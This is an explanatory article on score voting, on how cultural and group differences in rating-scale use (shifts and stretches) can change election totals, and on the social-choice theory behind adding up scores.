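# Cross-cultural differences in the use of rating scales and their effect on score voting

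## Scored ballots, rating scales and response styles

Score voting is an election method in which each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins. Reformers often call it range voting, and some researchers call it evaluative voting. An early form appeared in Sparta, which filled some offices by judging how loudly a crowd shouted for each candidate. Venice included rounds of scoring in its long procedure for choosing the doge, and Greece used a form of score voting in parliamentary elections from 1864 until it switched to party lists in 1923.

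Score voting lets voters express more than a ballot on which they can mark only one name. They can record that a second candidate is nearly as good as their favorite and a third is terrible, and a high score for one candidate does not limit the score they can give another. But people use rating scales differently, and survey researchers have found that some of these differences follow national and ethnic lines.

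In a small example election, three voters score three candidates, Ito, Lund and Mora, from 0 to 10. The third voter leaves Mora's line blank.

| | Ito | Lund | Mora |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Second voter | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Third voter | 3 | 8 | (blank) |
| Total | 15 | 21 | 16 |
| Average, with the blank as 0 | 5 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Average, without the blank | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Lund wins on the total. If all three voters had scored all three candidates, the average would have given the same order, because it is the total divided by the number of voters. But one voter left Mora blank. If the officials treat the blank as a 0, Lund still wins on the average, but if they leave it out, Mora wins with an average of 8 from two voters.

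The effect of leaving a candidate blank depends on the counting rule. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment at French polling stations in which the ballot paper stated that an unmarked candidate received 0. This was the worst grade at stations using a scale from 0 to 20, but the neutral grade at those using −1, 0 and 1. Organisers who leave blanks out of the average usually add a quorum, a minimum share of voters who must have rated a candidate, because otherwise a candidate known only to a few admirers could win.

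Approval voting is score voting with two grades, 0 and 1. Each voter marks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. If each of the three voters above approved everyone they had scored at 6 or more, Lund would have three approvals, Mora two and Ito one. But voters can choose a different threshold, and a stricter first voter might have approved only Ito.

A ranked ballot records only the order of a voter's preferences. The first voter would rank the candidates Ito, Mora, Lund, and her ranking would be the same if her scores had been 10, 1 and 0 instead of 10, 7 and 6.

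### Where people vote with scores

Few public elections use anything close to a full score ballot. The clearest current example is Latvia, where voters choose one party's list for the parliament, the Saeima, and may then mark individual candidates on it, for or against. Under the Saeima election law, a candidate's count equals the number of ballots for the list, plus the ballots with a "+" beside the name, minus the ballots with the name struck out. This is equivalent to giving each candidate 2 for a plus, 1 for no mark and 0 for a strike-out, so an unmarked name gets the middle score.

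Latvia's latest parliamentary election, on 3 October 2026, used a new ballot paper with "for" and "against" boxes instead of plus signs and crossings-out, but the votes were counted the same way. According to Daily Baltic's *Opposition voters backed candidates most strongly, while coalition voters marked most against* (2026), Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs received a positive mark on 70.2% of the votes for his party's Riga list, so his count was about 1.7 times the list's vote before deductions.

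In the same tally, supporters of different parties used the boxes differently. In one opposition alliance, Sovereign Power/Association of Young Latvians, 44 candidates each got a positive mark from at least a tenth of the alliance's voters. Voters for two governing parties, New Unity and the National Alliance, were the most willing to give negative marks, and in each of those parties ten candidates got a negative mark from at least a tenth of the party's voters. The pattern was similar at the previous election.

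This may well reflect discontent with people in office, but the marks alone are not enough to tell whether a party's voters like their candidates more than other parties' voters do or just mark more freely. In Latvia the ambiguity does limited damage, because the marks only reorder the names within one list and a party gains no seats when its voters mark generously. It could still matter within a list if one candidate's supporters mark more freely than another's.

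Marking ballots is an established option in Latvia. Daily Baltic's *Voters changed ballots nearly seven times more often in Latvia’s election* (2026) reported that Māris Zviedris, who heads the Central Election Commission, called it unusual and said it takes longer to count. The commission has no plan to end it.

In the United States the recent movement has been in the other direction. Fargo, the largest city in North Dakota, adopted approval voting by ballot initiative in 2018, the first US city to do so, and elected its mayor and four city commissioners that way, according to the Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* (2025). Under the earlier rule, candidates had won commission seats in crowded races with small shares of the vote. Gall (2025), in *Fargo’s odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, put those shares at about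 17% in 2018 and the winners' support at about 45% in 2024, after three city elections under the new system. Some of the rise would have happened even if nobody's opinion had changed, because a voter who may approve several candidates adds to the support of each.

State legislators ended the practice in April 2025. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) passed the House by 75 votes to 16 and the Senate by 38 to 8. It prohibits approval voting and ranked-choice voting (voters rank the candidates, and one is eliminated in each round of counting until another has a majority) for any local, state or federal office, and it voids conflicting city and county ordinances. The bill does not mention ballots with more than two grades, perhaps because no one in the state was using them. Reform Fargo, which had campaigned for the approval ballot, called on its supporters to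 get the ban overturned.

Weaker forms of score voting survive in some European elections. Baujard and colleagues point to French villages, where voters for the municipal council may cross out the names they do not want, and to Germany and Luxembourg, where a voter can give several points to one candidate. Political parties have gone further in their internal votes. The Bavarian branch of Germany's Pirate Party has scored would-be parliamentary candidates from 0 to 10, ranked them by average score and dropped anyone who averaged below 5.

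Campaigners in several countries want public elections to use scores too. In the United States, the Center for Election Science promotes approval voting, while the Equal Vote Coalition promotes STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the same ballots then decide a runoff between the two highest scorers. Supporters of scored ballots have long debated how many grades the scale should have. Many hold that more grades carry more information, but Baujard and colleagues call this debatable, partly because a longer scale may give voters more room to vote tactically.

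Score voting is so common outside politics that hardly anyone thinks of it as voting. Gymnastics judges give numbers, and exam boards pass candidates whose average mark clears a threshold. Members of the film academy in Hollywood have used a 0 to 10 scale to choose the nominees for the visual effects Oscar. When members of the United Nations Security Council gauge support for candidates for secretary-general, they mark each name "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". All of these bodies treat the same rating from different people as equivalent. Training and a written code make that plausible for gymnastics judges, but an electorate has neither.

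### From an opinion to a number

Suppose a voter is judging the candidate Lund. She recalls what she knows about him and forms a sense of how much she would like him to hold the office. The strength of that feeling, before she turns it into a number, is her latent preference. Nobody else can observe it, and she may have only a rough idea of it herself.

She then needs something to compare him with, such as the other candidates, the last mayor, or an ideal mayor. Lund may look excellent against a weak field and mediocre against the ideal, though her view of him is the same.

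Last, she has to choose a point on the scale, which means deciding what the points mean. She might give a 5 to a candidate she feels neutral about, or to one she finds barely acceptable. She might give a 10 to the best candidate available, or save it for a perfect one and so never use it. Most ballot papers specify little more than which end of the scale is good. Two voters with the same view of Lund can therefore score Lund 6 and 9 without either making a mistake.

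Baujard and colleagues use the term "calibration problem" for the step in which a person turns a preference into a vote under a given rule. Economists usually describe a preference as an ordering, such as a voter preferring Ito to Mora and Mora to Lund. Many sets of scores fit that ordering, including 10, 7 and 6; 10, 1 and 0; and 6, 5 and 4. A ranked count would treat these three ballots as identical, but a score count adds up the numbers, so each ballot would affect the candidates' totals differently.

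Which version she picks depends partly on how strongly she feels and partly on habit. If she thinks Lund is a calamity, scores of 10, 1 and 0 are accurate. But French schools mark out of 20, so a voter who went through them comes to a 0 to 20 ballot with a settled sense of what a 12 is worth. Another voter may simply dislike giving anyone a low mark. We could recognise this as a habit rather than an opinion about Lund because she would also avoid low marks when rating restaurants or her children's teachers.

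### Response styles, shift and stretch

In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Anne-Wil Harzing (2022) defines a response style as a systematic tendency to answer questionnaire items in a certain way whatever their content. She works with Likert scales, on which people say how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement. A score ballot has no statement to agree with, but the main response styles apply to it fairly easily.

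Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing, or of giving high ratings, regardless of what is being rated. Harzing also lists its reverse, a tendency to disagree and give low ratings. Extreme responding is the habit of choosing the end points of the scale more often than other people do, and midpoint responding is the same habit with the middle of the scale.

Imagine four voters with identical latent preferences about the three candidates. They like Ito least and Mora most, with Lund halfway between. The first has no marked style, and each of the others has one:

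| | Ito | Lund | Mora | Gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marked style | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Acquiescence | 5 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Extreme responding | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Midpoint responding | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The acquiescent voter has added 2 to every rating, so the distances between her ratings are the same as in the first row. A difference like this, which moves all of a person's ratings up or down by the same amount, is called a shift. The other two voters have kept the average at 5, but the extreme responder has widened the distances between ratings and the midpoint responder has narrowed them. A difference that widens or narrows these distances is called a stretch.

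Both fit in one line of algebra. Let *x* be the score a voter with no marked style would write. Then the score on the ballot is

5 + *b*(*x* − 5) + *a*

where *a* is the shift and *b* the stretch. The acquiescent voter has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The extreme responder has *a* = 0 and *b* = 2.5, and the midpoint responder has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5. Someone can of course have both habits at once, and a voter who adds 1 to everything and also halves the gaps would write 5, 6 and 7.

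The psychologists' response styles match the two arithmetical terms only approximately. Because the scale stops at 10, an acquiescent voter whose unstyled scores were 6, 8 and 10 and who wanted to add 2 would have to write 8, 10 and 10, and the gap between her two favourites would vanish. A strong extreme responder may write 0, 0 and 10, and a strong midpoint responder 5, 5 and 5. Both then erase distinctions they feel, which stretching the gaps evenly would not do.

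No one can identify a voter's response style from a single ballot. A voter who scores three candidates 5, 7 and 9 may be acquiescent or may think well of all three. Scores of 0, 5 and 10 may come from habit, strong feeling or strategy, since voters who want their ballots to have the most influence have a reason to use both ends of the scale.

If response styles were distributed randomly across an electorate, their effects might roughly cancel out. They are more worrying when they correlate with group membership, so that voters in one community tend to write 0, 5 and 10 where voters in another, with the same opinions, write 4, 5 and 6. Theorists who justify adding scores assume that strength of preference is comparable between people, but the count also requires the written numbers to be comparable. If groups use the scale differently, the total may not reflect what the voters want.

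## What differences in scale use do to a total

Some habits of scale use can change the winner of a score election, and others almost never do. A little algebra is enough to tell them apart. A voter with a shift and a stretch writes 5 + *b*(*u* − 5) + *a*, where *u* is her latent preference put as a score from 0 to 10. Part of this varies with the candidate and part is the same for all of them. If we gather everything that stays the same into one number, and call that number *a*, her score becomes

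*s* = *a* + *b*·*u*

For instance, a voter who halves the distance of each score from 5 gives 2.5 + 0.5*u*. She doesn't tend to rate high, but her *a* is 2.5 because she squeezes her scores towards the middle of the scale rather than towards 0.

Now suppose she scores two candidates, X and Y. The gap between her scores is

*s*(X) − *s*(Y) = *b* × [*u*(X) − *u*(Y)]

A voter's shift, *a*, is in both candidates' scores, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference between the candidates' totals is the sum of these gaps over all the voters, so a shift doesn't affect the result, provided the voter scores both candidates and has room on the scale to move both scores. Her stretch, *b*, stays in the sum and works as a voting weight. A voter with *b* = 0.5 moves the margin half as far as a voter who feels the same and has *b* = 1.

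A voter who scores generously does not help her favourite if she raises the rivals' scores by the same amount. A voter who gives every candidate a 10 affects the outcome no more than one who gives every candidate a 0. Similarly, approving every option in approval voting is equivalent to abstaining, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

### An election with 55 voters against 45

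In this example, 100 voters choose between X and Y. Fifty-five feel that X is worth 8 and Y is worth 4, and the other 45 feel the reverse. Feelings are equally strong on both sides, and X has more supporters. In the table, the 45 always report exactly what they feel, while the 55 use the scale in different ways.

| How the 55 use the scale | Their score for X | Their score for Y | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
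|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 8 | 4 | 620 | 580 | X |
| Add 1 to every score | 9 | 5 | 675 | 635 | X |
| Halve every distance from 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 537.5 | 607.5 | Y |
| Halve every distance from 5, then add 1 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 592.5 | 662.5 | Y |

If the 55 voters add 1 to their scores, both totals rise by 55 and X still leads by 40. If they halve the distances, X loses by 70, although nobody has changed their mind about either candidate and a majority still prefers X. Most ballots accept only whole numbers, so the 55 voters would have to round 6.5 and 4.5. Even with the rounding most favorable to X, to 7 and 4, Y wins by 580 to 565.

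Another way to read the result is that the 55 voters with halved gaps carry the weight of 27.5 ordinary voters, which is not enough against 45. X wins only if

55 × 4 × (stretch of the 55) > 45 × 4 × (stretch of the 45)

so the stretch of the 55 must be more than 45/55, or about 0.82, of the others'. X's supporters can afford to write gaps up to about 18% narrower than Y's supporters do. It makes no difference which camp has the unusual habit. If the 55 reported exactly and the 45 widened their gaps by a quarter, the ratio would be 0.8 and Y would win. If both camps narrowed their gaps equally, X's lead would shrink but X would still win.

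The threshold of 0.82 is specific to this example, because it depends on the size of the majority and the strength of feeling. With 60 voters against 40 and the same feelings, the ratio could fall to 0.67 before the result changed. If the 55 voters felt a gap of 6 points between the candidates and the 45 felt a gap of 4, X would win until the ratio fell to about 0.55.

Real electorates contain a mixture of habits on every side. Suppose one voter in five in each camp halved her gaps. X's lead would fall from 40 to 36, and X would still win. The general rule is easier to see if *d* stands for a voter's preference gap, *u*(X) − *u*(Y):

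margin per voter = (average *b*) × (average *d*) + covariance of *b* and *d*

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is negative here if voters who favour X tend to have smaller stretches. Since stretches are positive, the product of the averages always has the same sign as the voters' average preference, so only the covariance can reverse the result. When the 55 halve their gaps, the product is 0.725 × 0.4 = 0.29 and the covariance is −0.99. The sum is −0.70 per voter, so X loses by 70 points across the electorate.

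In a large electorate, the covariance will be close to zero if the way people use the scale is unrelated to their political preferences. Scale use distorts the total when one candidate's supporters leave smaller gaps between their scores for the candidates than the other's supporters do.

No one can detect this from the ballots alone, because a narrow gap may come from habit or from mild feeling. If the 55 had really felt 6.5 and 4.5, Y's victory would have been the result that advocates of score voting want, in which a minority that cares a lot outweighs a majority that cares less. To call the result a distortion, we need evidence from outside the ballots about how the voters use the scale.

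### Shifts that do not cancel

A shift cancels because it raises both of a voter's scores. If she leaves one candidate blank, it raises only the other.

Suppose all 100 voters feel X is worth 6, and everyone who has heard of Z, a local figure, feels Z is worth 5. Forty of the voters live in a community where people add 2 to every score, and only these 40 have heard of Z. They write 8 for X and 7 for Z. The other 60 write 6 for X and leave Z blank. If officials leave blanks out of the average, X averages 6.8 and Z averages 7, so Z wins even though every voter who scored both candidates put X higher. A quorum of half the voters would have prevented this, but a quorum of a quarter would not have. A quorum sets how many voters must score a candidate, but it doesn't correct for how generously they score.

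Counting a blank as 0 prevents that result, but shifts can still change the outcome. If 50 voters know only X, the other 50 know only Y, and each gives a 6 to the candidate they know, the totals tie at 300. If the voters who know X habitually add 1 to their scores, X wins 350 to 300, because the habit raises their scores for X but leaves their blanks for Y at 0.

The same problem arises wherever people rate only a few of many options. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) discusses the peer review of scientific papers, where a paper's acceptance may depend more on its reviewers' habits than on its quality. The missing ratings are not random either, since some reviewers prefer the best papers and others pick ones that are easy to reject. Allouah and colleagues treat two ballots as equivalent if multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant turns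 one into the other. They proved that when many ratings are missing, no reasonable rule that rescales each ballot separately can reliably recover the voters' preferences, even when all the voters agree.

Options that two voters have both scored give some help in correcting for these differences. In one example, a voter scores two options −2 and 0, and another scores the same two options 0 and 4. If the two voters have the same preferences, the second must spread scores twice as widely as the first, and the shared scores can be used to put their other scores on a common scale. This works only because the voters are assumed to agree. Voters in an election usually don't, so a wider gap between two candidates may reflect a stronger opinion rather than a different use of the scale.

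A shift can also affect the result when it would push scores past the end of the scale. Suppose the 55 supporters of X in the first example add 3 to every score. Their score for Y rises from 4 to 7, but their score for X can rise only from 8 to 10. The gap between the two shrinks from 4 to 3, as if these voters had used a narrower range of the scale, and Y wins by 745 to 730. A shift of 2 would have kept the gap at 4, because X's score would have risen to exactly 10.

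Adding points to every score matters most for voters who like several of the leading candidates. On a scale that stops at 10, someone who would otherwise score two candidates 9 and 7 but adds 2 to each writes 10 and 9, which halves her influence on the choice between them. Someone who starts from 5 and 3 can add 2 without losing any influence. The wording at the ends of a scale may reduce the problem. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate aspects of their lives on a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible"). They chose extreme-sounding labels so that fewer answers would cluster at either end.

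An approval ballot has only two grades, so a small shift in scores can have a large effect. Suppose the voters in the 55/45 election approve every candidate they would score at 5 or more. X receives 55 approvals and Y receives 45. If the 55 voters who prefer X add 1 to every score, which did not change the winner on the 0 to 10 scale, their score for Y rises from 4 to 5. They then approve both candidates, and Y wins by 100 to 55. The shift would not affect voters who decide whom to approve by comparing the candidates with each other instead of with a fixed standard.

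The cancellation also fails if a voter uses the scale differently for different candidates. In the French polling-station experiment, Baujard and colleagues found that the symbolic force of negative grades did not affect every candidate equally. A voter who avoids −1 for some candidates but not others changes the gaps between her scores, even though the effect looks like a uniform shift in a table of averages.

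### A curve that everyone shares

So far we have assumed that one more point of latent preference adds the same amount to a voter's score anywhere on the scale. In practice, voters may find it easy to tell a terrible candidate from a mediocre one but hard to tell a good candidate from a very good one.

A scoring habit can change the winner even when every voter shares it. Suppose all voters report their preferences exactly up to 5 but add only half a point for each point above 5, so a candidate they feel is worth 9 gets a 7. Of 100 voters, 55 feel X is worth 9 and Y is worth 5, and 45 feel X is worth 1 and Y is worth 5. With exact scores, X would win 540 to 500. Under the shared habit, the 55 voters give X a 7 instead of a 9, and Y wins 500 to 430.

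All 100 voters used the scale in the same way, but the result changed because the preference gap of X's supporters falls in the upper half of the scale, where the curve halves it, while that of Y's supporters falls in the lower half, where the curve does not. A curve that flattens towards the top tends to help a candidate whom everyone finds acceptable against one whom people love or hate, and a curve that flattens towards the bottom tends to do the reverse.

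*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), a study of survey scales, treats a shared curve in scale use as a separate problem from whether one person's 6 means the same as another's. Training all voters to use the scale alike would remove differences in stretch but not the curve. The curve's effect depends on how sharply it bends, and most people surveyed for the study used scales linearly or nearly so.

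### What has to be comparable

Economists who study social choice, the problem of turning individual preferences into a collective ranking, have worked out how comparable people's numbers must be to justify adding them. They list the changes to people's numbers that should leave the ranking the same. If adding any fixed amount to all of one person's numbers should leave the ranking the same, then the level of her numbers can't be compared with the level of anyone else's.

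d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, considered the case in which levels are not comparable but gaps are. For each person *i*, the ranking must stay the same when we replace *uᵢ* by

*αᵢ* + *β*·*uᵢ*

where *αᵢ* may differ from person to person and the positive number *β* is the same for all. In the terms of a ballot, everyone may have their own shift but they must share one stretch. They combined this requirement with three others:

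- The ranking of two options depends only on people's numbers for those two options (independence).
- If nobody is worse off under X than under Y and somebody is better off, X ranks higher (the Pareto principle).
- It makes no difference which person has which numbers (anonymity).

They proved that, with three or more options, ranking by the sum is the only rule that satisfies all four. The sum satisfies them because a personal shift adds the same amount to both options' totals. Showing that no other rule does is harder, but the proof can be followed with three voters. Suppose the voters value X at 8, 4 and 3 and Y at 2, 6 and 7, so that both totals are 15.

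| Step | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 4, 3 | 2, 6, 7 |
| Sort each list | 3, 4, 8 | 2, 6, 7 |
| Subtract the smaller number in each place from both lists | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Sort | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Subtract | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sort | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Anonymity, together with independence and the Pareto principle, lets us sort each option's list separately. Subtracting the same amount from both of one person's numbers is allowed because it is only a shift. The two lists end up identical, so X and Y must tie, and the same steps work for any two lists with equal totals. If one option has a larger total, it is better for somebody and worse for nobody than some list whose total equals the other option's, so by the Pareto principle it must win.

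One can object to the starting point, since it is strange to hold that we can compare how much two people gain but not how well off they are. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, called this basis "somewhat arbitrary" and derived a similar result with levels comparable as well. Comparing levels too makes more rules possible, so singling out the sum takes further conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain that one remaining alternative to the sum ranks options by the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst off. Requiring that tiny changes in well-being not cause jumps in the ranking excludes it.

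The assumption seems less strange for elections, where officials have good reason to count the differences a voter draws between candidates but ignore how generously she marks overall. If the candidate with the highest median grade wins, however, generosity can affect the result, because one voter who raises all her grades can change one candidate's median without changing another's.

d’Aspremont and Gevers had a planner in mind who makes judgments about welfare, and they expressly set committee decisions aside. Their numbers are people's actual well-being as the planner sees it. Baujard and colleagues point out that this branch of theory has little to tell us about how voters use a grading scale. It justifies adding up ballots only if the voters' stretches are equal, and that is a factual question.

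Suppose they are not equal and we have no way of comparing them. The ranking must then stay the same when we replace each person's *uᵢ* by

*αᵢ* + *βᵢ*·*uᵢ*

where the stretch *βᵢ* is also personal. This brings back a famous impossibility. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when people supply only rankings of three or more options, no rule can do all of the following: produce a consistent collective ranking in every case, respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair of options only by people's preferences over that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. Asking for numbers in place of rankings looks like a way out. But Amartya Sen proved in a 1970 book, *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, that the impossibility remains if nobody can compare the numbers between people, a result Sen (1999) recalled in his Nobel lecture.

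To see why, take a voter who feels 8 for X and 4 for Y. With *α* = −10 and *β* = 2.5, her numbers become 10 and 0. With *α* = 4 and *β* = 0.25, they become 6 and 5. In the same way we can turn her two numbers into any other two in the same order, say *p* for X and *q* for Y, by setting

*β* = (*p* − *q*) / (*u*(X) − *u*(Y)) and *α* = *p* − *β*·*u*(X)

Blackorby and Bossert use this construction in their proof. If none of these changes may affect the ranking, the only information left about X and Y is which one she prefers. Her score for a third candidate could help show whether the gap between X and Y is large or small by her own standards, but the independence condition does not allow the rule to use it. The rule can therefore use only voters' rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

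Officials can always add up the scores on the ballots, but score voting avoids Arrow's result by treating voters' gaps between candidates as comparable. That is why, in the 55/45 election, a change in how widely one camp spread its scores could change the winner. Rescaling every ballot to run from 0 to 10 before counting avoids relying on how widely voters spread their scores. However, it makes the weight of a voter's gap between X and Y depend on her scores for other candidates, so it gives up independence.

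### Knowing the stretches roughly

*Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) develops a range of assumptions between perfect comparability across people and none. In his Nobel lecture, Sen gave the example of the emperor Nero. We can accept without much difficulty that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we do not know exactly how to convert one person's feelings into another's.

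Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes a weighted sum whose weights are known only to lie within certain limits. One option ranks above another if it has the higher sum under every weighting within those limits, so some pairs may be left unranked.

Suppose a survey showed that the stretch of the 55 was between 0.9 and 1.1 times that of the 45. The result flips only below 0.82, so X would win anywhere in that range and we would not need a more exact estimate. If the range were 0.7 to 1.3, we could not tell which candidate the voters favoured overall.

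The 55 value a third candidate, W, at 5, and the 45 value W at 3. Everyone prefers X to W. The 55 prefer W to Y by 1 point, and the 45 prefer Y to W by 5, so Y beats W unless the stretch of the 55 is more than four times that of the 45. Even with the wide range, we can be sure that W should come last, though we can't choose between X and Y. Rough measurements of scale use can therefore settle many elections, but not close ones.

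### Which survey measures bear on a total

Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's scale use with two numbers, a "shifter" and a "stretcher" relative to the average respondent, and note that the main response styles correspond to these numbers. Extreme and midpoint responding change the stretch, so differences in these styles between groups that support different candidates matter most in an election decided on totals. Differences in acquiescence matter much less. If people in one country rate everything a point higher than people in another, the difference matters little unless voters leave many blanks, many scores sit near an end of the scale, or the ballot has only two grades.

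Researchers often measure extreme responding by counting how many of a person's answers fall on the end points of the scale, but a shift can raise this number. The 55 voters who added 3 to everything gave X a 10, so they would look more extreme on this measure than voters who wrote 8 and 4, even though their gap had shrunk from 4 points to 3. Frequent use of both ends is better evidence of a wide stretch than frequent use of one.

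The spread of one person's ratings across a set of items is a closer measure of her stretch, *b*. Because *s* = *a* + *b*·*u*, the standard deviation of her ratings, which measures how widely they vary around their average, is *b* times the standard deviation of her latent opinions. If two groups rate the same items and feel equally strongly about them, the ratio of their spreads is the ratio of their stretches, which can be compared directly with a threshold such as 0.82. But equal feeling is a demanding condition, because one group's ratings may be more spread out simply because its opinions are stronger.

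The corrections that survey researchers commonly use can miss the differences in scale use that affect a comparison of totals. Benjamin and colleagues observe that studies that follow the same people over time often adjust for each person's average level, which removes the shift but not the stretch, or how much of the scale each person uses. This correction would leave a group difference in stretch unchanged, and the shift it removes does not affect how totals compare anyway. Dividing each person's ratings by their spread would remove the stretch too, but also any real difference in how strongly people feel.

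## Whether unequal scale use makes a score election unfair

When the 55 supporters of X halved the gaps between their scores, Y won, although nobody had changed their mind. Whether this was unfair to the 55 depends on what we want a score election to do.

One answer, the welfare standard, is that the total should measure how much the voters as a whole favour each candidate. The voters as a whole favoured X, but Y got the higher total, so by this standard the narrow gaps caused a measurement error.

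The other answer, the procedural standard, is that an election is fair if every voter has the same options and the same mark has the same effect whoever makes it. By this standard the election was fair, because the 55 had the same ballot paper as the 45, could have written 8 and 4, and officials added everyone's numbers the same way.

### Voting as an exercise of power

Critics of scored ballots often object that the same score can mean different things to different voters. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who prefer ballots with verbal grades, wrote in 2011 that on a scale from 0 to 100, some voters may think 80 excellent and others may think it middling. Warren Smith, a longtime campaigner for score voting, replied to this kind of objection in *"Measurement theory" and its mis-application to attack Range Voting* (2013). He argues that voting is "an exercise of power,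 not a sentiment", and that the only true meaning of a vote is how the rules use it to produce a winner. He calls anything else a voter associates with a score "psychological baggage".

On this view, a 6 has the same exact value for everybody. Two voters who each give a candidate a 6 help her as much as one who gives her a 10 and one who gives her a 2. In *Balinski & Laraki's "measurement theory" attack on average-based range voting* (2013), an online discussion of Smith's essay, Abd ul-Rahman Lomax compared a score ballot to tossing equal weights into baskets, where each voter may toss up to a fixed number of weights into each candidate's basket. Voters don't need to be told what a weight stands for, because they can see its effect.

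In 2013, Richard Fobes asked a mailing list for voting reformers how advocates justify giving more influence to the voter with the bigger gap. A defender of the procedural standard can answer that both voters had the same influence available and one used more of it.

In *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, Hillinger (2005) argues against restricting how voters use the scale. He says conventional ballots differ from scored ones only in imposing such restrictions. On a ballot with one mark, for instance, a voter may give a 1 to only one candidate and must give the rest 0. Hillinger compares this to measuring a pile of sticks under a rule that only one may be longer than a metre. Teachers mark their pupils without any such rule, and he knows of no argument for imposing one on voters. Under score voting, every voter is equally free to write 6 and 5 or 10 and 0.

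The procedural standard also gives a reason not to correct the scores of particular groups. If officials multiplied one community's scores by 1.2 to make up for the narrow gaps between them, identical ballots would have different effects depending on who cast them. That would violate anonymity. *Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (Pivato, 2014) derives score voting from anonymity, equal treatment of the candidates and several other conditions. One can therefore argue for score voting from how it treats ballots, without claiming that different voters' feelings are comparable.

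### Adding up satisfaction

But few supporters of score voting rely on equal treatment alone, since a ballot with one mark also treats voters equally. They usually argue that scores show how strongly people feel, so the winner is the candidate who satisfies the electorate most. Smith himself defends the method with computer simulations that compare voting systems by the total satisfaction they produce. This defence works only if voters' scores are in comparable units. Supporters who use it weaken their case if they respond to the concern that scores may not be comparable by saying that scores have no meaning beyond their effect on the count.

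Hillinger argues that score voting follows from utilitarianism, the view that policy should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being. He explicitly assumes that we can read the scores as the voters' utilities and that the differences between scores are meaningful.

Hillinger also makes a good case for the welfare standard from self-interest. In his argument, delegates at a constitutional convention must choose a voting rule before they know which voters they will turn out to be. Each cares only about herself and has an equal chance of being anyone, so she does best, on average, under a rule that elects the candidate with the highest average utility. He concludes that the delegates would unanimously choose score voting.

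The same reasoning applies to the 55/45 election. A delegate with an equal chance of being any of the 100 voters has an expected utility of 6.2 if X wins and 5.8 if Y wins. If she knew that X's supporters would report only half the true gap between the candidates, she would expect Y to win and leave her worse off. She would then have a selfish reason to want a different ballot or a different way of counting. So the argument supports score voting only where voters' scores track their utilities in about the same way.

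If a voter halves the gaps between her scores, each point on her ballot represents twice as large a gain or loss as it otherwise would. This is a problem for Hillinger's view that measuring everyone's gains and losses on one voting scale makes them commensurable.

The philosopher Michael Morreau has studied the same problem in juries and expert panels. He writes in *Grading in Groups* that the combined result can sometimes be relied on to reflect the graders' opinion when everybody is known to have the same thresholds for each grade, but often cannot be otherwise. But *Supergrading* (Morreau, 2020) describes another way of combining grades, in which diverse standards help a group tell more items apart.

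Differences in scale use can help in a small approval election. Suppose 100 voters all feel that X is worth 8 and Y is worth 6. If they all approve anyone worth at least 5, the candidates tie at 100. If 40 of them require a 7 instead, X wins by 100 to 60, which is the right result. The stricter voters help here because everyone agrees about the candidates, whereas in the 55/45 election only one side had the unusual habit.

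Smith concedes something to the welfare standard in his own essay. He hopes that as many voters as possible will give their marks the same meaning the rules do, and expects elections to work better when they do. He also criticizes verbal grades because groups interpret words differently. In a 1968 study he cites, 25 students gave the phrase "slightly poor" an average of 8.48 on a numerical scale, while 25 housewives gave it 5.92. Smith asks whether it is democratically fair to "partially disenfranchise" housewives for interpreting a word differently.

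The students and housewives answered on a numerical scale, so the difference between them could come from how they used the numbers as well as how they understood the phrase. Smith is surely right that people from every culture agree that 3 is more than 2, but a score count also depends on how much more. He guesses that a 3 will stay comparatively unambiguous, and accepts that only experiments can show which scales work best.

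### Whether comparing feelings means anything

The welfare standard assumes that it makes sense to say one voter feels twice as strongly as another. Kenneth Arrow rejected this assumption in his 1951 book, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in Hillinger). He argued that if we can explain everything a person buys by giving her options the values 1, 2 and 3, we can explain it just as well with 1, 2 and 300, because only the order of the values matters. Her purchases don't show how much more she values one option than another, so we have nothing to compare with the strength of someone else's preferences.

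He added an example against one way of choosing the units, in which each voter's best option gets 1 and her worst gets 0:

| | First voter | Second voter | Third voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, with Z on the ballot | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Y, with Z on the ballot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| X, after Z withdraws | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y, after Z withdraws | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone puts Z last, at 0. When Z withdraws, each voter's lower-rated remaining option drops to 0. This multiplies the gap between X and Y by ten for the first two voters and by two for the third, so X overtakes Y. Arrow thought the withdrawal of a hopeless option should not change the outcome.

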